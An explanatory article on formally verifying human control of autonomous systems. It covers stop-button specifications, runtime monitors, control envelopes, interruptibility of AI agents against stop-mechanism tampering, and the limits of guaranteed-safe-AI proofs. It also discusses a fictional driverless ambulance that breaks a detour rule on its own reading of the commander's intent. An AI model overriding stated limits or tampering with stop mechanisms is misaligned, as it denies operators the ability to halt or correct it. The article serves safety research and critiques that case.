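# Formal verification of human control over autonomous systems

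## What human control means and what a formal proof is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it for decades to microchips, railway signalling and aircraft software, where a rare fault can kill people and testing can cover only a small share of possible situations. They have since applied it to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include drones, self-driving vehicles, some weapons, and AI agents that work through a task on a computer. For these systems, the property people most want to prove is often that a person stays in command. Proving this requires a mathematically precise definition of command, but people who write about human control have disagreed for more than a decade about what "human control" means.

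The operator is the person who commands or supervises the system while it runs. The deployer is the firm or public body that puts the system into service and decides how it will be supervised.

### Loops, control and oversight

The most common shorthand classifies systems by the operator's position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for approval before each action, for example when an AI agent needs approval for every payment. A person is on the loop if they watch the machine act and can intervene. A person is out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

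The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position but don't specify what the person can do from it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems in which the human only ticks a box to approve a decision the computer has already made, so the process is really automated. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in September 2026, writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the reviewer also needs permission, and the practical power, to act on an independent judgement in the time available. People on the loop may have the same problem. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles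 to be false, and asks whether someone today could overrule the system as he could.

Manheim and Homewood think it is more useful to distinguish control from oversight. They take their definition of control from the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In their sense, control happens before or while the system runs and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. A stop button is a form of control, while appeals against automated decisions and liability for harm are forms of oversight. The two overlap when someone monitors a system to prevent a failure, because an alarm helps prevent it only if the person who hears the alarm can act.

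Their definition of "control" includes automatic limits that involve no person. Human control is narrower, meaning a person's ability to start, limit, redirect or stop what a system does. Human oversight is the monitoring and reviewing of a system's behaviour, with or without the power to change it immediately. Lawmakers have not kept the terms separate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is titled "Human oversight", but as Crick notes, it includes, where appropriate, the ability to disregard, override or stop an output, which is control by any of these definitions.

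Manheim and Homewood argue that control without human supervision suffices only where designers have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must hold. Engineers do this routinely for a fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for a human to supervise but operates in a small and well-understood environment. Where the context shifts or the machine's scope of action has no fixed bounds, Manheim and Homewood think designing such controls will be impossible, at least until someone builds reliable models of the wider world. Proving something about an autonomous system requires the same formalisation.

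### Meaningful human control and its rival

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The phrase responded to worries about a responsibility gap, in which a weapon kills the wrong people and nobody can properly answer for it. Governments never agreed on a definition. The UN's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross kept the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons*, its statement of 18 November 2026. Three days later, the states in the talks gave the experts until 2028 to draft an instrument and put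 off deciding whether it would be binding, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026).

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known theory of meaningful human control in 2018. They adapted an account of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. They derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this account, and *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, 2021) restates them.

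The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare such a system to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. The behaviour of a system under meaningful control should likewise change with the relevant people's reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would not have this understanding.

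Tracking is harder to define than the thermometer example suggests, because people have both immediate and more distant reasons for what they ask. An agent may carry out exactly the step its user requested and still defeat the user's purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a failure of distal tracking, which can occur even when proximal tracking is impeccable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also challenge the theory they build on by asking whose reasons are relevant and how a machine would recognise a moral reason at all. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) takes an empirical approach, combining data on how drivers of partly automated cars behave with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. This is a sensible way to study a condition that is partly psychological, but it is far from a proof.

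Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", at least for armies. They argue that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and an operator who micromanages it. Such control, they say, relies on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and it loses the machine's advantage in speed. Their alternative is modelled on the military practice of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates, in this case including the machine, to work out the method.

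In their fictional example, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital on a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle has orders to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports it, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle goes ahead because the commander's intent was to save a life. Approval arrives after the detour has begun.

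Hepworth and colleagues regard this as command working as it should. Yet the vehicle breaks a rule that is easy to state exactly, such as "no detour above 5 per cent without the commander's approval". Its reading of the commander's intent excuses the breach, but nobody has stated that intent exactly. Command of this kind may well suit a battlefield better than control does, but the most important part of the machine's behaviour then depends on an interpretation about which little can be proved.

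### Model, specification, proof

A formal proof about a drone starts from a model, which is a mathematical description of the states the drone can be in and the steps between them. The specification is an exact statement of the property to prove, usually written in a formal logic. The proof shows that every behaviour the model allows satisfies the specification.

Take a drone with a stop button. A very small model might record whether the drone is flying, landing or halted, whether the operator has pressed stop, and whether the radio link is up. Three possibilities times two times two makes twelve states. The rules are that a flying drone begins to land if the button is down and the link is up; that a landing drone halts at the next step, and stays halted; that the button, once down, stays down; and that the link may drop or return at any time. The specification belongs to temporal logic,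 a logic for statements about time:

`G (stop → F halted)`

G stands for "globally" and means at every moment of every possible run. The arrow means "if … then". F stands for "finally" and means now or at some later moment. The whole formula means that at every moment, if the operator has pressed stop, the drone is halted then or later.

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state for a violation. Here it quickly finds one, in which the operator presses stop, the link drops and never comes back, and the drone flies on forever. The model checker prints that run step by step as a counterexample, which is much of the method's appeal to engineers. They could add a rule that a drone without a link lands by itself, or an assumption that a lost link always returns eventually. With either addition, the search finds no violation and the sentence holds. But a manufacturer can build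 the rule into the drone, while the assumption changes only the model, and anyone with a jammer can make it false.

The sentence also guarantees less than it seems to. F sets no deadline, so a drone that kept flying after the operator pressed stop and came down forty minutes later with a flat battery would satisfy it. A useful version has a time limit, such as halting within thirty seconds. The sentence doesn't guarantee that the operator can press stop either, because it is trivially true in a model where the button is never pressed. Someone also has to define "halted". The University of York, in its guidance on human control of autonomous systems, points out that a car may need only some tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port.

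A computer can easily check twelve states, but each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number, and thirty of them allow more than a billion combinations. Theorem proving avoids checking every state individually. A person or a program builds a logical argument, and a computer checks each step. Such an argument can cover infinitely many cases. For example, it can prove a property for a fleet of any size by showing that the property holds for one drone and still holds whenever another is added. The drawback is that a failed attempt doesn't show whether the property is false or nobody has found the right argument yet.

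Some models include chance. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to possible next states with specified probabilities. A checker can then compute, for example, the lowest probability that the drone halts within thirty seconds, whatever choices it makes. The specified probabilities come from outside the mathematics, and if they are wrong, a correct proof about the model may not hold for the real drone.

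A proof covers only the model and its assumptions. The twelve-state drone model doesn't include a battery, a motor that can seize, or an operator who might be looking at another screen, so a proof about it establishes nothing about them. Under the York guidance, assurance, defined as "justified confidence", should therefore cover both the safety of the system and whether the human controls are effective and reliable.

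### How much of control fits into a specification

*Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control as requiring five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Taken in their ordinary sense, some of these properties are much easier to write down for a proof than others.

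Emergency shutdown is the easiest kind of control to specify, and the earlier sentence about the drone, which includes a deadline, is already a version of it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre uses the same example, a proof that a human can shut a program down, and judges such proofs feasible for short programs and simple properties. Decision override is only slightly harder to specify. It requires that whenever the operator's command differs from the system's own choice, the system's next action is the one the operator commanded.

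A behavioural boundary can be written in logic if it concerns things the model contains, as in "never leave this area" or "never spend more than this sum". "Never do harm" can't be specified this way until someone has listed what counts as harm in terms of the model's states. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define a moral domain of operation alongside the technical one, so that the boundary reflects what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A proof could then show that the system stays within the boundary, but whether the boundary is in the right place remains a moral judgement.

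Whether a specification can cover goal modification depends on how the machine represents its goal. If the goal is a stored value, such as a destination, the specification can require that a new order replace that value and that the machine then head for the new destination. An AI system that learned its goals in training may have no single component that represents them, in which case the specification has nothing to refer to.

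Comprehensibility fits formal proof worst because, much like tracing, it depends on a person's understanding as well as on the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that uses a visual message and a loud sound to call its driver back but does not monitor the driver's state. Even if an engineer proved that the alarm sounds at every handover, the driver could still be asleep.

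*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a more demanding version of shutdown for AI agents, called interruptibility. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The tampering requirement is awkward to verify. If the model gives the agent no action that affects the stop mechanism, the proof is trivial and worth very little, because the real agent may have such an action. The document also advises developers to make shutdown a privilege of the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning. This should help with proof as well as safety, since a small separate mechanism is far easier to model than the agent it stops.

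Aguirre concludes in *Control Inversion* that this kind of control over a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is essentially unattainable, but allows that a path might exist in theory through formally verified systems that developers extend slowly and with extreme care. The paper compares human overseers to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the company. A verified stop button would still work for that executive, but it would be harder to know when to press it, which depends on comprehensibility, the property least open to proof.

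Evidence about human control therefore has to come from several sources. Proofs can settle whether a modelled machine obeys its operator, whether machine and operator together stay safe under a stated model of human error, and whether an AI agent can get past an approval step, where it must wait for a person's permission. Theorems about idealised AI systems address when such a system would be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction and shutdown without resisting. They also address which questions about programs no general method can decide. Only experiments on people can show whether real supervisors notice a fault in time or simply accept the machine's output. Records from deployed systems show how often operators intervene and what it costs a deployer to keep them there. Liability law determines who pays after a failure, and therefore how much a deployer or an operator stands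 to gain from taking human control seriously. Company commitments and technical standards are evidence of what developers have promised to build.

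## Proofs that a machine obeys its operator

Unlike the twelve-state model, the software of a real drone adjusts the motors many times a second and works with speeds and distances that vary continuously, so no checker can visit all its states. Researchers handle this in two main ways. They can isolate the part of the software that makes the high-level choices and check only that, or they can leave the choices open and prove that any choice within certain limits keeps the machine safe.

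### Checking the part that decides

In an unmanned aircraft, an autopilot usually holds the heading and height, while a separate program decides where to go and what to do when something breaks. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) write the deciding program as a rational agent, one with explicit reasons for its choices. The agent has beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). Here a belief is just an entry in a list that the program keeps. The programmer also supplies plans, which are rules for acting on the entries. For example, a drone's agent might have a plan to drop its current goal and adopt the goal of landing when "the operator has pressed stop" appears among its beliefs.

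Verification starts with a list of every message the agent can receive from outside, such as "stop received" and "obstacle ahead". The check represents sensors as messages that may or may not arrive, and motors as commands that the agent sends. A model checker runs the agent's program against all combinations of the incoming messages, including some that would never occur in practice, so any property that passes holds however the outside world behaves. The checker can explore the program itself, so engineers don't have to build a separate model of the agent, which might be inaccurate.

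Many useful properties fail this test because the outside world may do anything. Engineers therefore add assumptions, for example that every command to land eventually leads to a message that the drone is on the ground, and deduce stronger conclusions from them. That assumption stands in for the behavior of the motors, the battery and the air, and someone has to justify it separately, by testing or with the mathematics of control systems. Dennis and colleagues want such assumptions stated openly because a detailed model of the environment tends to hide them, perhaps even from the people who built it.

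Leaving out the world also changes what the proof establishes. An ordinary safety property has the form `G ¬bad`, where ¬ means "not", and requires that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with `G B(¬bad)`, where B means "the agent believes". They argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes is unsafe.

Even with this proof, the operator may be unable to stop the drone. If the drone's receiver has failed, the belief that someone has pressed stop is never added to its list. The drone then satisfies "whenever the agent believes the operator has pressed stop, it intends to land" even though it keeps flying. The proof is still useful because it rules out a drone that registers the order and does something else, a fault that better radios wouldn't fix.

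### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Researchers tried the method early on in aviation. The maker of an ordinary aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot's decisions, because regulators assume a qualified crew. Webster, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the maker of an unmanned aircraft may have to show that its software decides as a pilot should. They used the British Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words, as their standard and picked three rules from it. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right. Near an aerodrome, it must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. The last rule, that it may not taxi without permission, is a small case of human control.

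The decision-maker had two versions. One was a simple set of if-then reactions, and a standard model checker verified each rule in milliseconds. The other was a rational agent with 44 plans, and verifying a single rule took minutes or hours. In both versions, stand-ins for the sensors and the navigation system could send alerts at arbitrary times, and the simulated air traffic controller could grant or refuse clearance. For the rational agent, the taxi rule became "whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance". Both versions satisfied all three rules.

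Webster and colleagues then planted a fault by removing the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft would now start turning right to avoid an oncoming object and then turn left to follow its route. The model checker found the fault. Similar checks have also found unplanted faults. An order to move to a new position could leave one satellite's agent trying to reach two places at once if it arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line. Testers could easily miss this failure of goal modification because it appears only when the order arrives at the wrong time.

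The researchers also made the agent more sophisticated. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a sensible pilot would turn left too, despite the rule. The improved agent did so and broke the rule as written. Webster and colleagues then rewrote the specification so that the required turn depends on what the agent believes the other aircraft intends, and the agent passed again. A machine could check this exception because the researchers had written it down. In the example by Hepworth and colleagues, nobody had stated exactly the intent that led a driverless ambulance to break its rule. Webster and colleagues' proof now shows that the agent obeys their version of the rule, but only an aviation authority can say whether that version is acceptable.

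In this small trial, Webster and colleagues chose clear rules and left out those that give specific heights and distances. They also assumed that the aircraft's real control software would match their model. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, Fisher says he aims to keep the rational agent as small as possible, because verifying very large ones is probably infeasible. Richer specifications are also harder to check. Fisher gives the example of a robot that, when asked something, must, with at least 80 per cent probability, believe that the request was made and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. This combines belief, intention, time and probability, and logicians had not yet studied such combinations in much detail.

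Later work on certification divides an autonomous system into three layers and proposes a different role for regulators at each. The reactions layer contains fast feedback, such as an autopilot holding a course. The rules layer applies written regulations, which researchers would like regulators to start publishing in logical form. The principles layer deals with cases where following a rule would be wrong. For example, a failing drone might have to enter a forbidden but empty area to avoid crashing into a crowd. Regulators can't list all such cases in advance, but they could state priorities, and engineers could verify that an agent respects those priorities if its program represents them explicitly. The same work suggests deriving the properties to prove from what humans must demonstrate to hold a licence. Engineers would then add properties that examiners never test because they take them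 for granted in people, such as a pilot's wish to survive the flight.

### Obeying the order and stopping too late

Suppose a drone's agent passes every check, and it provably answers each stop message with a command to brake. The operator also wants the drone to be at rest within three seconds:

`G (stop → F≤3 halted)`

F≤3 means "at some moment within the next three seconds". The drone flies at 15 metres per second, takes 0.6 seconds to react, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it loses 5 metres per second of speed every second. During the reaction time it covers 15 × 0.6 = 9 metres. Braking from speed v at rate b takes v/b seconds and v²/2b metres, here 3 seconds and 22.5 metres. Altogether the drone needs 3.6 seconds and 31.5 metres, so the specification fails. The checker returns a counterexample:

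| Time since stop | Speed | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 0 m | operator presses stop |
| 0.6 s | 15 m/s | 9 m | braking begins |
| 3.0 s | 3 m/s | 30.6 m | deadline passes, drone still moving |
| 3.6 s | 0 m/s | 31.5 m | drone halts |

The drone in this run fails because of its speed and brakes, although the agent makes no wrong decision. A check of the agent alone leaves out both factors.

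The counterexample also helps engineers see what they could change. The specification holds if 0.6 + v/5 is at most 3, so they could limit the speed to 12 metres per second. They could also keep the speed and fit brakes that decelerate at 6.25 metres per second squared, or ask the operator to accept a deadline of four seconds. The checker can confirm that each of these works, but people have to decide whether four seconds is soon enough.

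### Limits that keep every choice safe

The drone ordered to stop is a hybrid system because it combines a discrete event, the order, with continuous motion. It has too many possible speeds and positions to list, so a proof has to use the equations of motion.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, did this for cars. They formalised Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye has used as the basis for its self-driving car. For one car following another, the rules define a safe gap:

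`gap ≥ v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b_min − v₂²/2b_max`

Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ is the leader's speed, and ρ is the reaction time. The follower's maximum acceleration is a, its guaranteed braking rate is b_min, and the leader's maximum braking rate is b_max. If the right-hand side is negative, the required gap is zero. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at a for the whole reaction time while the leader brakes at b_max. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance.

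The drone's 31.5 metres comes from a special case of this formula, in which a wall replaces the leading car (v₂ = 0) and the drone does not accelerate during the reaction time. If the drone could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before reacting, it would need 35.6 metres.

Both cars may accelerate or brake freely within their physical limits when the gap is large enough, but the follower must brake at b_min or harder when it is too small. Engineers call such a set of permissions a control envelope, and a proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it.

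Strauss and Mitsch used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that cars keeping to the envelope never collide. Their proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and would stop no further along the road than the leader if, from this moment on, the follower braked at b_min and the leader at b_max. This is true at the start, and the proof shows that it remains true after any permitted choice and the motion that follows, and therefore after any number of choices. The speeds, gap and braking rates are left as symbols, so a single proof covers all their permitted values.

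Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe gap is the smallest possible: with any smaller gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. Both results also hold for cars driving towards each other in one lane. They left sideways movement to future research, and their equations omit tyre friction, which would require more advanced mathematics to model.

A control envelope is a behavioural boundary in Aguirre's sense, and it applies whether a person, a hand-written program or a neural network makes the choices inside it. The boundary also restricts the operator. If the operator orders the following car to speed up when the gap is too small, a car that keeps to the envelope will brake instead. No design can both obey every override and always keep a safe gap, so the specification has to state which takes priority.

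### Handing over to a simpler controller

The proof helps only if the real controller stays within the envelope. One way to ensure this is to derive the controller from the envelope. Strauss and Mitsch pick one action wherever the envelope permits several, prove that the result is a special case of the envelope, and translate it into Python using rules they have proved correct if rounding errors are ignored. For controllers that aren't derived this way, such as a neural network trained on driving data, engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the unverified controller and switches to a simple verified one in time to prevent harm.

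Software can generate the monitor from the verified model. The monitor compares the machine's state before and after each step and raises an alarm if the model does not allow that step. In one simulation, Strauss and Mitsch gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, but nothing in the simulation acted on it and the cars collided. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision.

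The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A drone flying towards a wall at 15 metres per second needs 31.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance only every 0.2 seconds, the drone may cover another 3 metres between checks, so the monitor must intervene at 34.5 metres. The backup can be very simple because it only has to brake.

Runtime assurance can also provide the kind of separate stop mechanism that the Singapore Consensus recommends for AI agents, if the operator's order goes directly to the monitor and makes it switch to the braking controller. Fisher told MIRI about a related trend in robotics towards adding a "governor" that assesses the safety or ethics of each proposed action before the robot takes it.

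Monitors can also check a proof's assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that checks during the journey whether the conditions assumed in its proof still hold. If they don't, a backup takes over that relies on weaker assumptions but gives weaker guarantees. This depends on sensors that can detect the change and on a safe fallback. A fixed-wing aeroplane, for example, can't stop in mid-air as a hovering drone can.

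### How far proofs reach into neural networks

Runtime assurance avoids having to prove anything about the network. Proofs about the network itself are difficult because of its size and the lack of a specification. A network that steers a drone computes a function from sensor readings to motor commands, so engineers can ask whether its output stays within bounds for every input in some range. It is harder to state a property to prove for a network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend stating the property for the vehicle as a whole, for example that it doesn't hit anyone, because engineers can define that even when they can't define correct recognition. The proof must then assume something about how the recogniser fails.

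Proofs about an agent's beliefs are hard to extend to neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, which closely resembles the property that Dennis and colleagues check. A rational agent keeps its beliefs in a list that a model checker can read. Checking a neural network would first require a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult.

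Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The most promising current approach for neural controllers seems to be to find a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property to be proved. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one.

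The drone and the wall provide a simple example, if one ignores the reaction time. Let C be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, d − v²/10. As long as C isn't negative, the drone can still stop in time. Instead of following a whole flight, a checker only has to show that from every state where C is zero or more, the network's next command keeps C at zero or more. A person can write this certificate by hand. That may be hopeless for a power grid, so researchers train a neural network to produce a candidate certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. The checker still has to bound the controller's commands over all the relevant states, and if the training produces no valid certificate, it remains unknown whether the controller is safe.

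Ammann proposes that the programme's tools should support certificates for such systems, and its strongest practical example is conventional software. In HACMS, an American military research programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. As of 2026, certificates are a plausible way to prove that a neural controller keeps a modelled machine stable or within a region. No comparable method exists for proving that a large language model will do what its operator means, because nobody knows how to state that claim formally.

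### When the model of the world is wrong

The drone with a speed limit of 12 metres per second provably halts within three seconds. If a heavy load reduces its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it takes 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 seconds and misses the deadline. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the loaded drone has.

Critics' main objection to relying on proofs for AI safety is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can turn the relevant parts of the physical world into such a system. Engineers exhaustively checked the design of a landing computer for the Perseverance Mars rover. This ruled out certain design errors for all permitted inputs, but it did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, although carmakers have good reason to want one. Proving that a new virus is harmless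 would be harder still, because it would require a model of the human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal involving biology amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The best-known programme for proofs on this scale is Dalrymple and colleagues' "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, within the world model, the system meets the specification, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. World models range in quality from black-box simulators trained on data, to models that experts have fully audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. A single system may combine them, for example by using a strict model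 of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a drone that makes ten decisions a second for an hour, n is 36,000. The guarantee is then about 96.5 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 70 per cent if ε is one in a hundred thousand. But ε has to come from observation or judgement, so the final figure is no more certain than that estimate, however rigorous the proof.

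Designers can also replace a single value with a range and require the proof to hold for every value in it. If the drone's braking may be anywhere from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, the three-second specification holds only up to 9.6 metres per second, so the extra caution lowers the drone's permitted speed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people, whose behaviour no model predicts accurately. The model would allow each person a set of possible behaviours, and the proof would have to cover all of them, which matters most when the person is the operator.

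Dalrymple and colleagues next argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system may predict the world well using billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret, much as a person can catch a ball without being able to write down its trajectory. A verifier needs a model that people have good reason to trust, and an AI's success in acting on the world doesn't provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that keeping a model interpretable may sometimes make it less accurate.

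Finally, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to a test with hidden ones. But it doesn't justify the word "guaranteed". Critics can accept the argument and still say that a proof based on an uncertain model gives an estimate. For the drone, that estimate may be very good, because braking is easy to measure. Harm to a society or an ecosystem is much harder to model, so even a flawless proof could be of little use there.

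Some of the goals that Dalrymple and colleagues propose largely avoid the difficulty, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips with a provable remote kill switch. Both are quite close to the narrow, machine-level properties that verification already handles well. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself.

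### A research programme turns to software

The programme that Ammann directs was meant to test these ideas in practice. Dalrymple was its first director. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to it. The original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies the AI's actions.

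The plan has since changed twice. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why the agency cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the competition to tools for building and checking formal models and proofs. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, but that progress in AI had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

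In early December 2026, the open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page sought teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break what they build. The programme has moved to software, where the objection about world models is weakest, because software already consists of symbols and testers can attack the assumptions directly. ARIA does not concede the objection in any of its stated reasons, and Ammann still lists energy grids and medical devices among later targets.

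Ammann expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, so trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. For the drone, this means measuring how hard it brakes with a full load. If the proof covers the operator as well as the drone, someone also has to specify how the operator might behave.

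## Proofs that include a model of the human operator

A drone that provably halts within three seconds of a stop order can still hit someone if the operator gives the order ten seconds late, or never gives it because they think the drone is already landing. Proofs about the machine alone don't cover these failures, so researchers add the operator to the model as a second process that runs alongside the machine and can make mistakes.

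### Operators who misread the machine

An automation surprise happens when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the system is in one mode and the operator believes it is in another. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to search for such surprises by computer. Rushby represents both the machine and the operator's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the system works, as sets of states and rules. A model checker then runs the two models side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

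The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to stop the climb there. Soon after 4,000 feet the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling off and put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, now without an upper limit. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The function had armed and then disarmed itself, and the only sign was a small display that went blank. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

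Rushby's autopilot model has two variables, one for what the autopilot is doing and one for whether capture is armed. The mental model has a single variable, for whether the pilot expects the climb to stop at the chosen altitude. The specification requires the two models to agree:

`G (pilot expects a limit ↔ (capture armed or levelling off))`

Here ↔ means "exactly when". In 0.24 seconds, on a PC of the late 1990s, the checker found the sequence that had caught out the crew:

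| Event | Autopilot | Capture armed | Pilot expects a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | climbing | no | no |
| pilot arms capture | climbing | yes | yes |
| aircraft nears the altitude | levelling off | no | yes |
| pilot changes the climb rate | climbing | no | yes |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding the chosen altitude. Rushby added this repair to the model and ran the check again. It failed because a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" partway up would now disarm capture without knowing it, so the climb would have no limit when it resumed. Rushby changed that rule too. In the next check, Rushby found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would believe they had cancelled the limit, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made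 the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, and the check passed after exploring all seven reachable states.

The last repair is less reassuring than the others. In the model, when the autopilot ignores a button press, the pilot's expectation doesn't change either, so the check assumes pilots know the button does nothing at that moment. A pilot who didn't know would still be surprised. Rushby also had no evidence that the model matched the real autopilot, and meant it only to demonstrate the method.

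Rushby then modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip the pilot's expectation at any time. The check now failed in many ways. It passed once Rushby had added a light that shows whether capture is armed, had the pilot look at it before every action, and required agreement only just after the pilot acts. This result doesn't cover a pilot who is too busy to look at the light, and estimating how often that would happen requires a model with probabilities.

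### Fatigue and workload as probabilities

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models the human operator of a surveillance drone. Part of the motivation was an accident with a Global Hawk, a large military drone. The operator commanded it to taxi at 6 knots, but its mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots and it ran off the runway.

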